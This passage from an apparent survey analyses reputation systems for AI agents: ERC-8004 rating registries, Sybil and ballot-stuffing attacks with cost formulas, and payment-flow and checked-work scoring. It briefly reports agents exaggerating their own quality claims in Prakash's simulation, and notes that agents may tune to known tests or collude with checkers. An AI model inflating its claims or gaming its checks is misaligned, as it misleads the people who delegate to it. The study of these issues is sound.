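Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, in which researchers decided how many raters would lie and how. ERC-8004, Ethereum's standard for agent registries, provides records from a live system. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) first appeared in draft in August 2025, and the registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Within four months they held more than 150,000 publicly viewable ratings on three blockchains.

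### What the registries hold

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain and whose past entries nobody can edit. Programs stored on it, called smart contracts, accept new entries according to fixed rules. Whoever submits an entry pays a small fee, called gas. ERC-8004 defines three such contracts for each blockchain.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and an owner. The number links to a registration file, in which the owner describes the agent and lists its addresses, such as an A2A agent card or an MCP server. The owner can register first and add the file later, or never. Ownership is a transferable token. A transfer clears the agent's payment address but leaves the ratings attached to the number, so a buyer also acquires the seller's record.

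The reputation registry holds the ratings. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe the contents of one feedback record:

- the number of the rated agent
- the blockchain address of the rater
- a value, which is a whole number with a stated number of decimal places
- two free-text tags that can say what the value measures, such as "uptime"
- an optional link to a file, which can name the task or the tool used and include a proof of payment

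A rater can revoke a record, which marks it as revoked without deleting it. Anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the client received a refund.

Records can contain very little information. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows one from the day after the launch, in which a rater gave agent 14645 a value of 80. The record has no tags, and its only comment is "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." A delegator cannot tell from this record whether the agent ever did a job for the rater.

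The validation registry is for independent checks. An agent's owner asks a chosen validator to examine a piece of work. The validator might rerun the job or verify a cryptographic proof that the right program ran, and then it posts a result. This registry could supply checked outcomes, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks as of May 2026, when their study period ended.

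### Who may rate

The rules on rating became looser with each version. In the first draft, both the rater and the rated agent had to register, and the rated agent, on accepting a task, gave its client permission to leave feedback. A later version from Ethereum dropped registration for raters but still required the rated agent's signed permission, and it limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed contract has no permission requirement or fixed scale. Any address can rate any agent at any time, except addresses belonging to the agent's owner or an authorised operator, and the value can range from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

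Requiring permission kept strangers from bad-mouthing an agent, but it also let the agent refuse permission to a client that seemed likely to complain. FIRE has a similar weakness, because its agents choose which references to show. Requiring permission also didn't stop an operator from authorising its own false clients, and according to the later draft it "only partially mitigates spam". The remaining rule bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily evade it by sending a little money to a new address and submitting the rating from there.

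The reputation registry has a function that returns the mean of an agent's ratings. The caller chooses which raters and tags to include, so there is no official score. De Rossi and colleagues left harder tasks, such as judging raters and combining different kinds of feedback, to outside services.

### What was in them by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026.

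| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Most of the 173,000 registrations were placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never had a registration file. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. A declared service may not work, so even the 3–15% may overstate how many agents a delegator could hire.

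*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis by OB-David of Ethereum up to 9 June, found that 95% of 34,338 agents had no raters. Of the rated agents, 89% had exactly one rater. Registered agents rarely rated each other, and most ratings came from ordinary blockchain accounts. LLM agents can also operate these accounts, so people didn't necessarily write the ratings. Commenters on the analysis added that agents may evaluate one another elsewhere without recording it on a blockchain.

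Xiong and colleagues counted a record as having evidence of an interaction if its file contained a payment proof or named an A2A task or MCP tool. Because raters might have hired an agent without including this information, the researchers also searched Base for the type of transfer used by x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services automatically. Only 6.2% of raters had made such a transfer to anyone during the study period, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Most ratings therefore lack supporting evidence, but the jobs may still have taken place, since the search would miss clients that paid in another way, paid from a different address or used a free agent.

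Even honest ratings may be impossible to compare. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists example tags for uptime in percent, response time in milliseconds and revenue in dollars. An agent that takes 560 milliseconds to respond gets a value of 560, so a plain average over all tags would reward slower agents. Even ratings with the same tag may use different scales. Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings on Ethereum with the tag "review", whose median was 4 and whose maximum was 100, apparently because some raters used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. Quicknode (2026), whose website lets users browse the registries, computes its scores only from values between 0 and 100 with approved tags. But if a rater enters five stars as a 5, it still counts as 5 out of 100.

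Agents rated on two blockchains provide a rough test of whether the scores reflect quality. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The raters on the two chains may have been measuring different things, in which case a delegator could not treat either score as a general measure of quality.

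### What it costs to move a score

Because the contract accepts almost any value, one rating can move an agent's mean to any target. If the agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, and the attacker wants a mean of τ, the necessary rating is

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

Suppose an agent has ten ratings averaging 85, and its owner wants an average of 90. A single rating of 140 (11 × 90 − 10 × 85) would achieve that. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

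A service that reads the registry can prevent this by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker then has to submit several ratings of 100. The number needed, rounded up, is

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

In the example, this is 10 × 5 / 10 = 5. The fifteen ratings then add up to 850 + 500 = 1,350, and their mean is 90. If the agent had 100 ratings averaging 85, its owner would need fifty new ratings of 100 to reach the same mean.

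Lowering a rival's score is often easier than raising one's own. If ten ratings average 95, adding a zero cuts the mean to about 86, while adding a 100 raises it only to about 95.5. Most ratings in the registries are in the upper part of the scale, which favours bad-mouthing.

Few agents have enough ratings to make either attack difficult. For ratings that appeared to use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needed one more rating of 100 to reach 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The median fee for submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. An attacker doesn't need false identities, because the contract lets one address rate the same agent repeatedly. One rater on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

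The median agent on Base with any traceable payments had received $0.70 in total, or 259 times the cost of one rating. This is a loose measure of the incentive to cheat, because it counts everything the agent had earned rather than the extra business a better score would bring, and it omits payments that the researchers could not link to a single agent. The sums were small, but they could grow if delegators used these scores to decide how much to spend. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a delegator doing so could risk any amount of money, because the registry sets no limit.

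Using the median instead of the mean limits the effect of a single extreme rating. If the ten ratings averaging 85 are three 80s, four 85s and three 90s, adding a rating of 140 leaves the median at 85. Statisticians compare the two by their breakdown points, the share of false data needed to move a result arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is zero for the mean and 50% for the median.

The median is much less helpful against a batch of plausible ratings. In this example, five ratings of 100 raise both the median and the mean from 85 to 90. The attacker needs ten to push the median above every honest rating. If an agent has only one rating, as most rated agents on Ethereum probably do, the median offers no extra protection, because once the attacker adds a second rating, the median is the same as the mean.

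### Tracing raters to a common funder

To estimate how many raters were false identities, Xiong and colleagues traced the money. A new address cannot pay gas until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency, and that first transfer is public. The method has four steps:

1. For each rater, find the address that first sent it currency.
2. Find that funder's own first funder, and continue back to the start of the chain.
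3. Group together all raters whose chains start at the same address, including raters on different blockchains.
4. Flag the raters in these groups as Sybils.

The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders, because a contract may be shared infrastructure. They then removed all ratings from flagged raters and recalculated every agent's score.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
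| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged ratings left most rated agents with no score. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones had raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base.

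The Ethereum pattern looks like ballot stuffing. Of the rated agents there with a valid file and a declared service, which are the ones a delegator would be most likely to consider, 81% had flagged ratings. The lower scores on BNB Smart Chain could be bad-mouthing, but they could also come from a program that submits 70 by default, which would pull down good scores without targeting anyone. One group of 20 raters wrote about three-quarters of all the feedback on that chain, and 73% of that group's ratings were exactly 70.

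### How far the funding test can be trusted

A shared first funder suggests common control but doesn't prove it. A cryptocurrency exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one address. Xiong and colleagues don't describe any step to exclude exchange addresses, which are often ordinary accounts that their filter for smart contracts wouldn't catch. A platform that pays its users' gas fees could cause the same problem. Following the chain back through several funders makes false matches more likely, since two strangers may be linked only by an exchange that funded someone several steps earlier.

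The test can also miss Sybils. If an operator withdraws money from several exchanges and uses each withdrawal to fund a different rater, the raters appear to be unrelated. The main rule also excludes addresses whose first funder was a smart contract, so it missed one of the study's clearest cases of coordination. An operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100 in ten consecutive transactions, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. The researchers found the operator through a separate check of the funding transactions.

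Raters' behaviour is better evidence of common control than shared funding alone. On Ethereum, nine raters with a common funder submitted 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were scores of 100. The group of 20 on BNB Smart Chain submitted 6,295 ratings in its busiest 24 hours. Independent clients would be unlikely to produce these patterns. But the study gives no error rate for the funding test, and these few groups are not enough to show that the thousands of other flagged raters were also under common control.

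On Base, flagged raters submitted 713 of the 770 records with a payment proof. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are little evidence that feedback is genuine, because the contract does not check them and a rater can enter anything. However, they traced the payment codes in 669 of the 770 records to real transfers, and 668 of the transfers went to the same escrow service, which holds a client's money until the job is done. At least 612 records were therefore both flagged and linked to a real payment. Operators may have paid their own agents to make the ratings look genuine, or a platform may have funded the addresses of real customers. The funding test can't distinguish between these explanations.

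The percentages are best read as the share of raters whose independence is doubtful. Doubtful independence is still a serious problem for any score that adds up reports, since the Beta system and most others assume independent raters. An honest monitoring service might post accurate measurements from fifty addresses, but a delegator should not count it as fifty clients.

### The designers' reply

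The designers expected other services to build reputations for the raters themselves, and never meant the raw average to be a trust score. The specification warns that unfiltered averages invite Sybil attacks, and according to Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library that reads the registries, the caller must supply a non-empty list of raters to get an average. On this view, the registry is a public store of unfiltered ratings, and even a large number of worthless ones does no harm to a delegator that ignores them.

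This is a reasonable division of labour in principle. Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out Sybil-proof scores that ignore who the raters are, and using a list of chosen raters avoids that problem. Some services already work this way. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) describes a score that relies on a set of trusted raters, who are all expected to use the same format.

Xiong and colleagues reply that the missing parts did not yet exist in the form the designers had expected. There was no general system for judging raters. Filtering by tag could not make ratings comparable because people used the same tag with different scales. Even an outside service with a sophisticated formula would still rely on feedback that is easy to fake and rarely tied to a job.

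Other software may also ignore the warning. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal): ERC-8004 Feedback Summary (Informative)* specifies a signal made up of an agent's average score and number of ratings. Both are easy to inflate unless whoever computes them first chooses which raters to count.

The designers' answer is also hard for a newcomer to use. The wholesaler's bookkeeping agent has never dealt with any of the raters, so it has no basis for choosing a list. It can adopt a service's list, but then it has to decide which service to trust. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers present the same problem.

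### Proposed repairs and later developments

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

1. Define a single test for whether an agent is live, and hide the rest from search results.
2. Give every tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for overall ratings.
3. Replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ratings, and limit how much one rater can contribute.
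4. Require evidence of an interaction, or at least show how many ratings have it.
5. Make influence more expensive as more money depends on the score, for example by requiring raters to put down a deposit that they lose if a dispute shows the rating to be false.
6. Group raters by funder or verified identity, cap each group's influence, and bar an owner's whole funding group from rating the owner's agents.

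They did not build or test the revised system. The second change and the limits on each rater look safest, because they remove obvious errors with little effect on honest raters. The other changes involve harder trade-offs. A strict evidence rule would exclude clients of free agents, and an operator could still satisfy it by paying itself. Deposits discourage small clients from reporting, just as entry fees keep out poor newcomers. A cap on each funding group would count thousands of customers of one exchange as a single rater, and a careful attacker would get around it by using several exchanges.

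In June 2026, after the study period ended, the Pocket Network Foundation and several partners submitted a draft extension to the standard called ERC-8294 (林, 2026, *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*). It would let a delegator require that several validators, run by a minimum number of independent operators, check an agent's work. The draft leaves the reputation registry unchanged. It would also need a reliable way to tell whether two operators are independent, which is the same problem that makes Sybil raters hard to identify.

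Later counts, though less reliable than the study's, suggest that ratings are still concentrated. In early December 2026, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, from a site that tracks automated finance, showed 2.36 million registrations and 912,753 ratings. Ten addresses had written 34% of the ratings, and 92% of rated agents had only one rater. But the site's registration count had earlier jumped from 941,317 in ASPERN's *Overview* to 1,644,924 in ASPERN's *Six risks, banded*, while its count of agent-to-agent jobs on Base rose by less than 0.1%. The site may have begun to cover more blockchains, so its totals are weak evidence of growth and not safely comparable with the figures for May.

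## Anduin: rating providers by who pays them

ERC-8004 ratings are cheap to fake. *Anduin*, a November 2026 proposal from Circle Research, replaces them with a score based on the payments a provider receives from buyers who use the same services as the delegator. A fake buyer can raise a provider's score only by spending money at services the delegator already pays.

The payments are made through the x402 protocol. When a program requests a paid service, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A third party called a facilitator posts the payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee. The median payment in Anduin's data was one cent, far too little to fund an independent check of each job.

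Circle Research's parent company, Circle, has a commercial interest in this market. It issues USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar (The Paypers, *Circle launches agent discovery layer for USDC payments*). *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis from the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the value of x402 payments was in USDC.

### Maximum flow and the Bazaar system

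Maximum flow is the most that can pass from one point to another through a network of pipes with fixed capacities. A cut is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the two points, so the flow between them cannot exceed the combined capacity of any cut. The maximum flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applied this idea to online marketplaces. Each pipe joins two accounts that have traded successfully, and its capacity is the total value of those trades. Before a purchase, Bazaar calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller, and flags the purchase if the flow is less than the price. If a fraudster's accounts have traded thousands of dollars with one another but only $5 with honest users, an honest buyer can spend at most $5 with them before Bazaar raises a flag.

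The fraudster might still take many $5 orders before the first complaint arrives. Bazaar prevents this by subtracting the price of each purchase from the pipes along its path until the buyer gives feedback. Positive feedback restores the capacity and adds a direct pipe between buyer and seller. Neutral feedback, or none by a deadline, only restores the capacity, while negative feedback makes the subtraction permanent. The fraudster can therefore never steal more than the value of its genuine trades with honest users.

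Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from five categories of eBay's British site, covering 8.9 million purchases. Among users with at least five transactions, it wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of the purchases that ended in positive feedback. They calculated that Bazaar would have flagged about £165,000 of purchases that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total.

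Bazaar checks whether a single purchase is safe, but a delegator choosing among agents needs to rank them. Maximum flow alone ranks sellers poorly because the buyer's past spending caps every seller's score, and many sellers tie at that cap.

### Three scores from the same payments

Anduin considers only short paths. Each path runs from the delegator to a provider it has paid, then to another buyer that has paid the same provider, and then to a new provider that this other buyer has also paid. The capacity of each link is the amount paid.

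Suppose the bookkeeping agent has paid $4 to a currency-conversion service. Buyer U has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to agent B. Buyer V has paid $1 to each. Anduin offers three ways to score B, which give different results for these payments:

- The **flow score** is the ordinary maximum flow. Both paths begin with the bookkeeping agent's $4 link, so B scores 4.
- The **sum score** gives each buyer a separate copy of that $4 link. U's path can carry 4 and V's can carry 1, so B scores 5.
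- The **amplified score** multiplies the $4 link by the number of buyers who have paid both the service and B. There are two, so the link can carry 8, and U and V share this capacity. U's path alone can carry all of it, so B scores 8.

If *w* is the amount paid, D the delegator, K a provider it already pays, U another buyer and X the new provider, the sum score is

score(X) = Σᵤ min[ Σₖ min(w(D,K), w(U,K)), w(U,X) ]

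The sum and amplified scores take account of how many other buyers chose the same provider, which the flow score often cannot do.

### Why more identities do not raise the score

Suppose an attacker owns provider X and creates any number of false buyers. Together, these buyers spend *m* dollars at the honest providers the delegator already pays. The proof that X's flow score cannot exceed *m* has four steps:

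1. Every path to X passes from one of the delegator's known providers to another buyer who has paid X.
2. By assumption, no honest buyer has paid X, so the attacker owns every such buyer.
3. The link from a known provider to a false buyer can carry only what that buyer paid the provider. All the links of this kind together can carry *m*.
4. These links form a cut between the delegator and X, so the flow to X is at most *m*.

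The amplified score has the same limit because it widens only the delegator's own links, which are not part of this cut. In the sum score, each false buyer adds at most what it paid the known providers, so the false buyers together add at most *m*.

Splitting the money among a thousand identities leaves the total at *m*. The attacker can also move any amount from its false buyers to X at little cost, since it keeps the money. But these payments cannot bypass the limit at the known providers.

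Simpler ways of using the same data lack this protection. Ordinary collaborative filtering, which many shopping sites use for recommendations, would count how many buyers of the delegator's known providers have also paid X. An attacker could add one to that count with each false identity by making two tiny payments, one to a known provider and one to X. If the score were the total those buyers had paid X, an attacker could raise it with a single false buyer, by making a tiny payment to a known provider and then a large one to X.

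### The test on 813 buyers

The researchers collected 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. They computed the scores from payments in the 90 days up to 21 June, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers paid anyone in those 30 days. Of these, 813 tried a new provider that had at least two earlier buyers, so the results describe a small, active minority of buyers.

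The 813 buyers had an average of 381 providers each to choose from. The researchers measured how often each score ranked the buyer's actual choice first. They then added an attacker's provider to the data and calculated the least the attacker would have to spend to reach a given place in all 813 rankings.

| Score | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 |
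|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by buyers with a shared provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified score is about as accurate as collaborative filtering, but manipulating it to put a provider in first place costs 23 times as much. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. The flow score predicts poorly because it produced ties for 78% of buyers.

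The amplified score's accuracy rose to 23.6% when the researchers used the logarithm of the amount paid, so that a few large payments would not dominate. They did not measure the attack cost with that setting. With a logarithm, splitting a payment among several buyers increases its total weight. One buyer who pays $8 gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.2, while eight buyers who pay $1 each together get 8 × ln 2, or 5.5. An attacker could therefore regain some of the advantage of false identities, so it would be misleading to pair the 23.6% accuracy with the $8,259 cost.

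### What the cost of attack leaves out

The cost of attack is a useful measure because it gives a price without requiring a guess about how many raters will lie. But the cost varies widely between buyers, which the 20% figure doesn't show. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, yet an attacker could take first place in its ranking under the amplified score for $291, or 2.3% of that. The attacker only has to outscore the best honest candidate, however much the buyer has spent in total.

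Whether $291 is enough to deter an attacker depends on what first place is worth. At the median price of one cent, $291 equals 29,100 payments, so an attacker selling one-cent lookups would probably lose money. An invoice agent with access to supplier payments could recover the $291 from one theft. Past spending, the measure used in the test, doesn't indicate how much an attacker could take from the next job.

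The calculation also counts the money spent at honest providers as lost, although the attacker receives services in return. If the attacker can use or resell those services, the attack costs less.

Stannat and colleagues' point about total gain applies here too. Once an attacker has paid for a set of false buyers, it can have them pay twenty-five of its providers instead of one. This lets it fill the top of the list for little more than first place alone would cost. *MeritRank* (2022) classes maximum flow as vulnerable to Sybil attacks under its own definition.

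The measured costs may also be too high because of network fees. The researchers added $0.017 to both the weight and the cost of every payment, assuming that the attacker pays the fee. Under x402, the facilitator normally pays it, so a payment of $0.001 would add $0.018 to the weight but cost the attacker only $0.001. If an attacker could make all its payments this way, reaching first place for all 813 buyers would cost about $460 instead of $8,259. Facilitators might notice and refuse such traffic, but Anduin's proof does not depend on this and cannot guarantee it.

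### When the attacker is already a known provider

The proof assumes that the delegator's known providers are honest. Suppose instead that the attacker runs the currency-conversion service and earned the bookkeeping agent's $4 by doing good work. The attacker then creates 1,000 buyers, each of which pays $4 to the service and $4 to X, and the money never leaves the attacker's control.

X's flow score is still 4, because the bookkeeping agent's $4 link limits it. But X's sum and amplified scores rise to 4,000, and would keep rising with more false buyers. So once the attacker owns a single known provider, the sum and amplified scores, which predict well, lose their protection. The flow score stays limited but predicts badly. EigenTrust's spies used a similar tactic.

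The other main assumption is that no honest buyer has paid the attacker. *Anduin* argues that any such payment would reflect genuine service, but sellers can also deceive buyers. If X tricks U into paying it $8, the attacker gains $8 and X scores 4 under all three methods without spending anything at the known providers.

Being cheated can also worsen a delegator's later rankings. Once the bookkeeping agent pays X, X becomes one of its known providers and a starting point for new paths. Anduin has no negative feedback to remove X, although a delegator could keep its own exclusion list. The lack of negative feedback does prevent bad-mouthing, because extra payments cannot lower a provider's score.

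Anduin limits an attacker's score but not its total theft, because an attacker that cheats one delegator can use the same score to cheat the next. *AgentValve*, a proposal from October 2026, adapts Bazaar's stricter rule to LLM agents. A program on the blockchain approves a payment only if enough unused capacity connects the two agents, and it reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Negative feedback removes the capacity permanently. A malicious buyer could therefore destroy capacity by complaining about good work, so AgentValve limits the number of links in a path between two agents. If the limit is *H*, an attacker can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents for each dollar it has paid them.

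In simulations with up to 10,000 false identities, honest agents' possible losses stayed within AgentValve's limit. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment, so the method suits larger jobs better.

### What a payment proves

A payment shows that someone bought a service but doesn't show whether the service was good. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent can pay twice for the same company filing, or pay the agreed price and then use figures from the wrong market. Correcting the answer later does not reverse a settled payment, so the payment still adds to the provider's record just as payment for a satisfactory job would.

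Repeat business is better evidence, but 51.1% of the buyer–provider pairs in Anduin's snapshot had only one payment. The amplified score did best when it counted the different days on which a buyer paid a provider, ranking the buyer's next provider first 25.5% of the time. Anduin left this version out of the attack tests because it could not put a price on the days an attacker would have to wait. The accuracy test measures only how well a ranking predicts buyers' next choices, so a ranking could score perfectly and still recommend bad providers if buyers often chose badly.

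It is also unclear who the buyers are. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) classified 136.7 million x402 payments made on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. It classified 21% as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, usually ones with a common funder. Some of these groups may belong to companies that fund their customers' wallets, so these payments aren't necessarily all fake. Only 15% of payments reached anyone outside an identified group.

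These percentages don't apply directly to Anduin's test. Most of the fictitious payments came from a burst of self-payments in November 2025, before Anduin's data begins, and Anduin's researchers also removed self-payments. Payments inside an isolated group also don't affect a delegator that shares no providers with that group. Ling and colleagues found that the 40 largest recipients had almost no payers in common.

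Anduin treats each wallet as a separate buyer, even if one operator runs several. If some of the 813 test wallets shared an operator, they might buy the same services. One wallet's purchases would then predict another's, and the ranking would seem more accurate than it would be for independent buyers.

Many buyers may not be LLM agents. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, and estimated that only 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining value came from AI agents. The test for agents was strict about variety, so it may have missed agents that use only one service. An ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent and may keep paying a provider only because nobody has changed its code. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes one wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days. If ratings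 were based on the number of payments, that address would appear to be extremely strongly endorsed.

### New buyers and new providers

A delegator that has never paid anyone has no known providers, so Anduin cannot score any candidates for it. A new provider also has no score until it receives a payment from someone who shares a provider with the delegator. The second problem affects many providers because turnover is high. By Bitquery's count, nine in ten of the addresses that received this type of payment on Base in August 2026 had received none in July.

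*Anduin* suggests that new buyers start with a curated list. Circle already runs one, the Agent Marketplace, and says it checks that each listed service is working and screens it against sanctions lists (Circle, 2026). Neither check measures the quality of the work, and the delegator would again depend on a central operator to choose its first providers.

*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposed TraceRank, an earlier ranking for x402 services that avoids the problem for new buyers by giving everyone the same scores. Some wallets start with a reputation drawn from outside sources, such as trading records or social networks. A provider's score depends on the average reputation of its payers, with more weight on larger and more recent payments. Wallets with no reputation add nothing, so many new fake buyers cannot raise a provider's score.

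However, averaging lets an attacker lower a rival's score. TraceRank weights each payment by the logarithm of one plus its value in dollars. Suppose a rival's entire score comes from one $100 payment by a reputable buyer. An attacker could halve that score for $4.64 by sending the rival 464 one-cent payments from wallets with no reputation, because together they would have as much weight as the $100 payment. (This ignores the small effect of the payments' ages.) Shi and Joo report no test of TraceRank, and its results would depend heavily on who sets the starting reputations.

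A new Bazaar user can ask existing members to vouch for it, which puts those members' own capacity at stake if the newcomer cheats. A newcomer who knows nobody can take on some of the risk itself by depositing money with the marketplace in return for links worth the same amount. The marketplace keeps the deposit if the newcomer commits fraud, so the fraudster gains nothing. This works because Bazaar has an operator to hold the money and buyers who report fraud, while Anduin has neither.

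## Records of checked work, kept separately for each skill

Unlike a payment, a checked outcome is evidence that the work was correct. But a reputation system must still select the outcomes relevant to a given job.

### Why a claim can be worse than no information

The easiest information to get about an agent is its own card, which might advertise 95% accuracy. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated what happens when delegators believe such claims. The ten agents' true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, while the other three exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest.

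Over 100 tasks, a delegator that always hired the agent with the highest claim got work with an average quality of 0.55, because it hired an exaggerator every time. Choosing at random gave 0.68, and choosing by true quality gave 0.95. Prakash then varied the share of exaggerators, how much they exaggerated and the size of the pool. The claims were still of some use in 26 of the 36 combinations. In the other 10, believing them was worse than choosing at random, and in most of those at least 30% of agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount.

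A small test with real models had a similar result. Prakash told one copy of Claude Haiku to answer in only one or two sentences and gave it the highest claimed quality of three agents. On ten reasoning tasks, choosing agents by their claimed quality scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random scored 9.30. But always choosing the best model, Claude Sonnet, also scored 9.30, so accurate information brought no benefit over chance. Sonnet also graded the answers, including its own.

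Prakash proposes labelling every quality claim with its source: the agent itself, the software that observed its past jobs, a trusted third party, or an external benchmark. A delegator could then ignore what agents say about themselves. The proposal does not yet include a way to identify trusted issuers, sign their claims, or make those claims expire. The 0.95 in the simulation also depends on the verified scores being perfectly accurate, which no real check can guarantee.

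### What a check can establish

The delegator and the agent can agree on how to check the work before it starts. Tomašev and colleagues call their version "contract-first decomposition". The delegator hands over a task only if it can verify the result precisely, and otherwise splits the task into smaller parts until it can. The bookkeeping agent might separate invoice matching from the disputed credit notes, which it could send to a human accountant.

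The proposal includes four ways to check a result. The delegator can test it directly or pay an independent auditor to check it. The agent can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed program on the agreed data, although the proof does not show that the program suited the job. Several agents can also judge the result, with a reward for those who agree with the majority.

Once the work passes its check, the delegator signs a receipt naming the agent, task, date and specification. The receipt then goes into the agent's record. If someone finds an error months later, the system can lower the agent's score even if it is too late to recover the payment. But a receipt is only as reliable as the delegator that signs it, so ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing are still possible. Tomašev and colleagues would require a delegator that disputes a result to post a bond, which makes false complaints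 more expensive. Receipts are more convincing if the data and test are available for others to repeat the check.

Even accurate receipts can be misleading if an agent chooses easy work, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. Suppose agent B accepts every batch of invoices. It gets 98% of clean digital invoices right and 80% of blurred scans, so with equal numbers of each, its record is 89%. A rival that accepts only clean invoices and gets 95% of them right has a better record, even though B is more accurate on clean invoices. To compare the two fairly, the delegator needs to know how difficult their jobs were.

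A client may also reject work that passes an automated check. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI models had written to fix real problems. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. They also rejected about a third of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some rejections were about style, but others were for changes that broke other code or did not fix the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to revise their work, so current agents may do better.

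Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written for one fix can reject a different fix that also works. A useful record therefore identifies the test as well as the result.

### One card for each kind of work

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate reputation card for each kind of work. Every checked job adds an entry with the result, how it was checked, how strong that check was, and any later dispute or penalty. When a delegator needs a security audit, the system reads only the security card, and gives more weight to recent entries and to jobs that passed a stronger check.

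In one example, a client needs an audit of a blockchain program that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate in automated tests. Another has completed 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 expert-reviewed security audits at 85%. The first agent leads by 92% to about 87% if the system pools all the jobs, but the second leads if it counts only security work. The first agent would still be behind if it had done ten audits checked only by automated scanners. The system could reject the first agent or require a larger deposit from it.

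Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design. They only rank checks by strength, placing expert review above automated tests and automated tests above static code analysis, so a scoring formula would still need to set how many static analysis passes equal one expert review. They also expect agents to tune themselves to known tests and collude with their checkers, so they suggest assigning checkers at random and having a second checker confirm important results.

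*DART* (2026) combines the two approaches. It lists each agent's abilities by skill and also keeps one overall reputation score for the agent. An overall score would suit a record of honesty, but *DART* updates its score from the agent's performance and failure rate, so good work in one skill could still help the agent win jobs in another.

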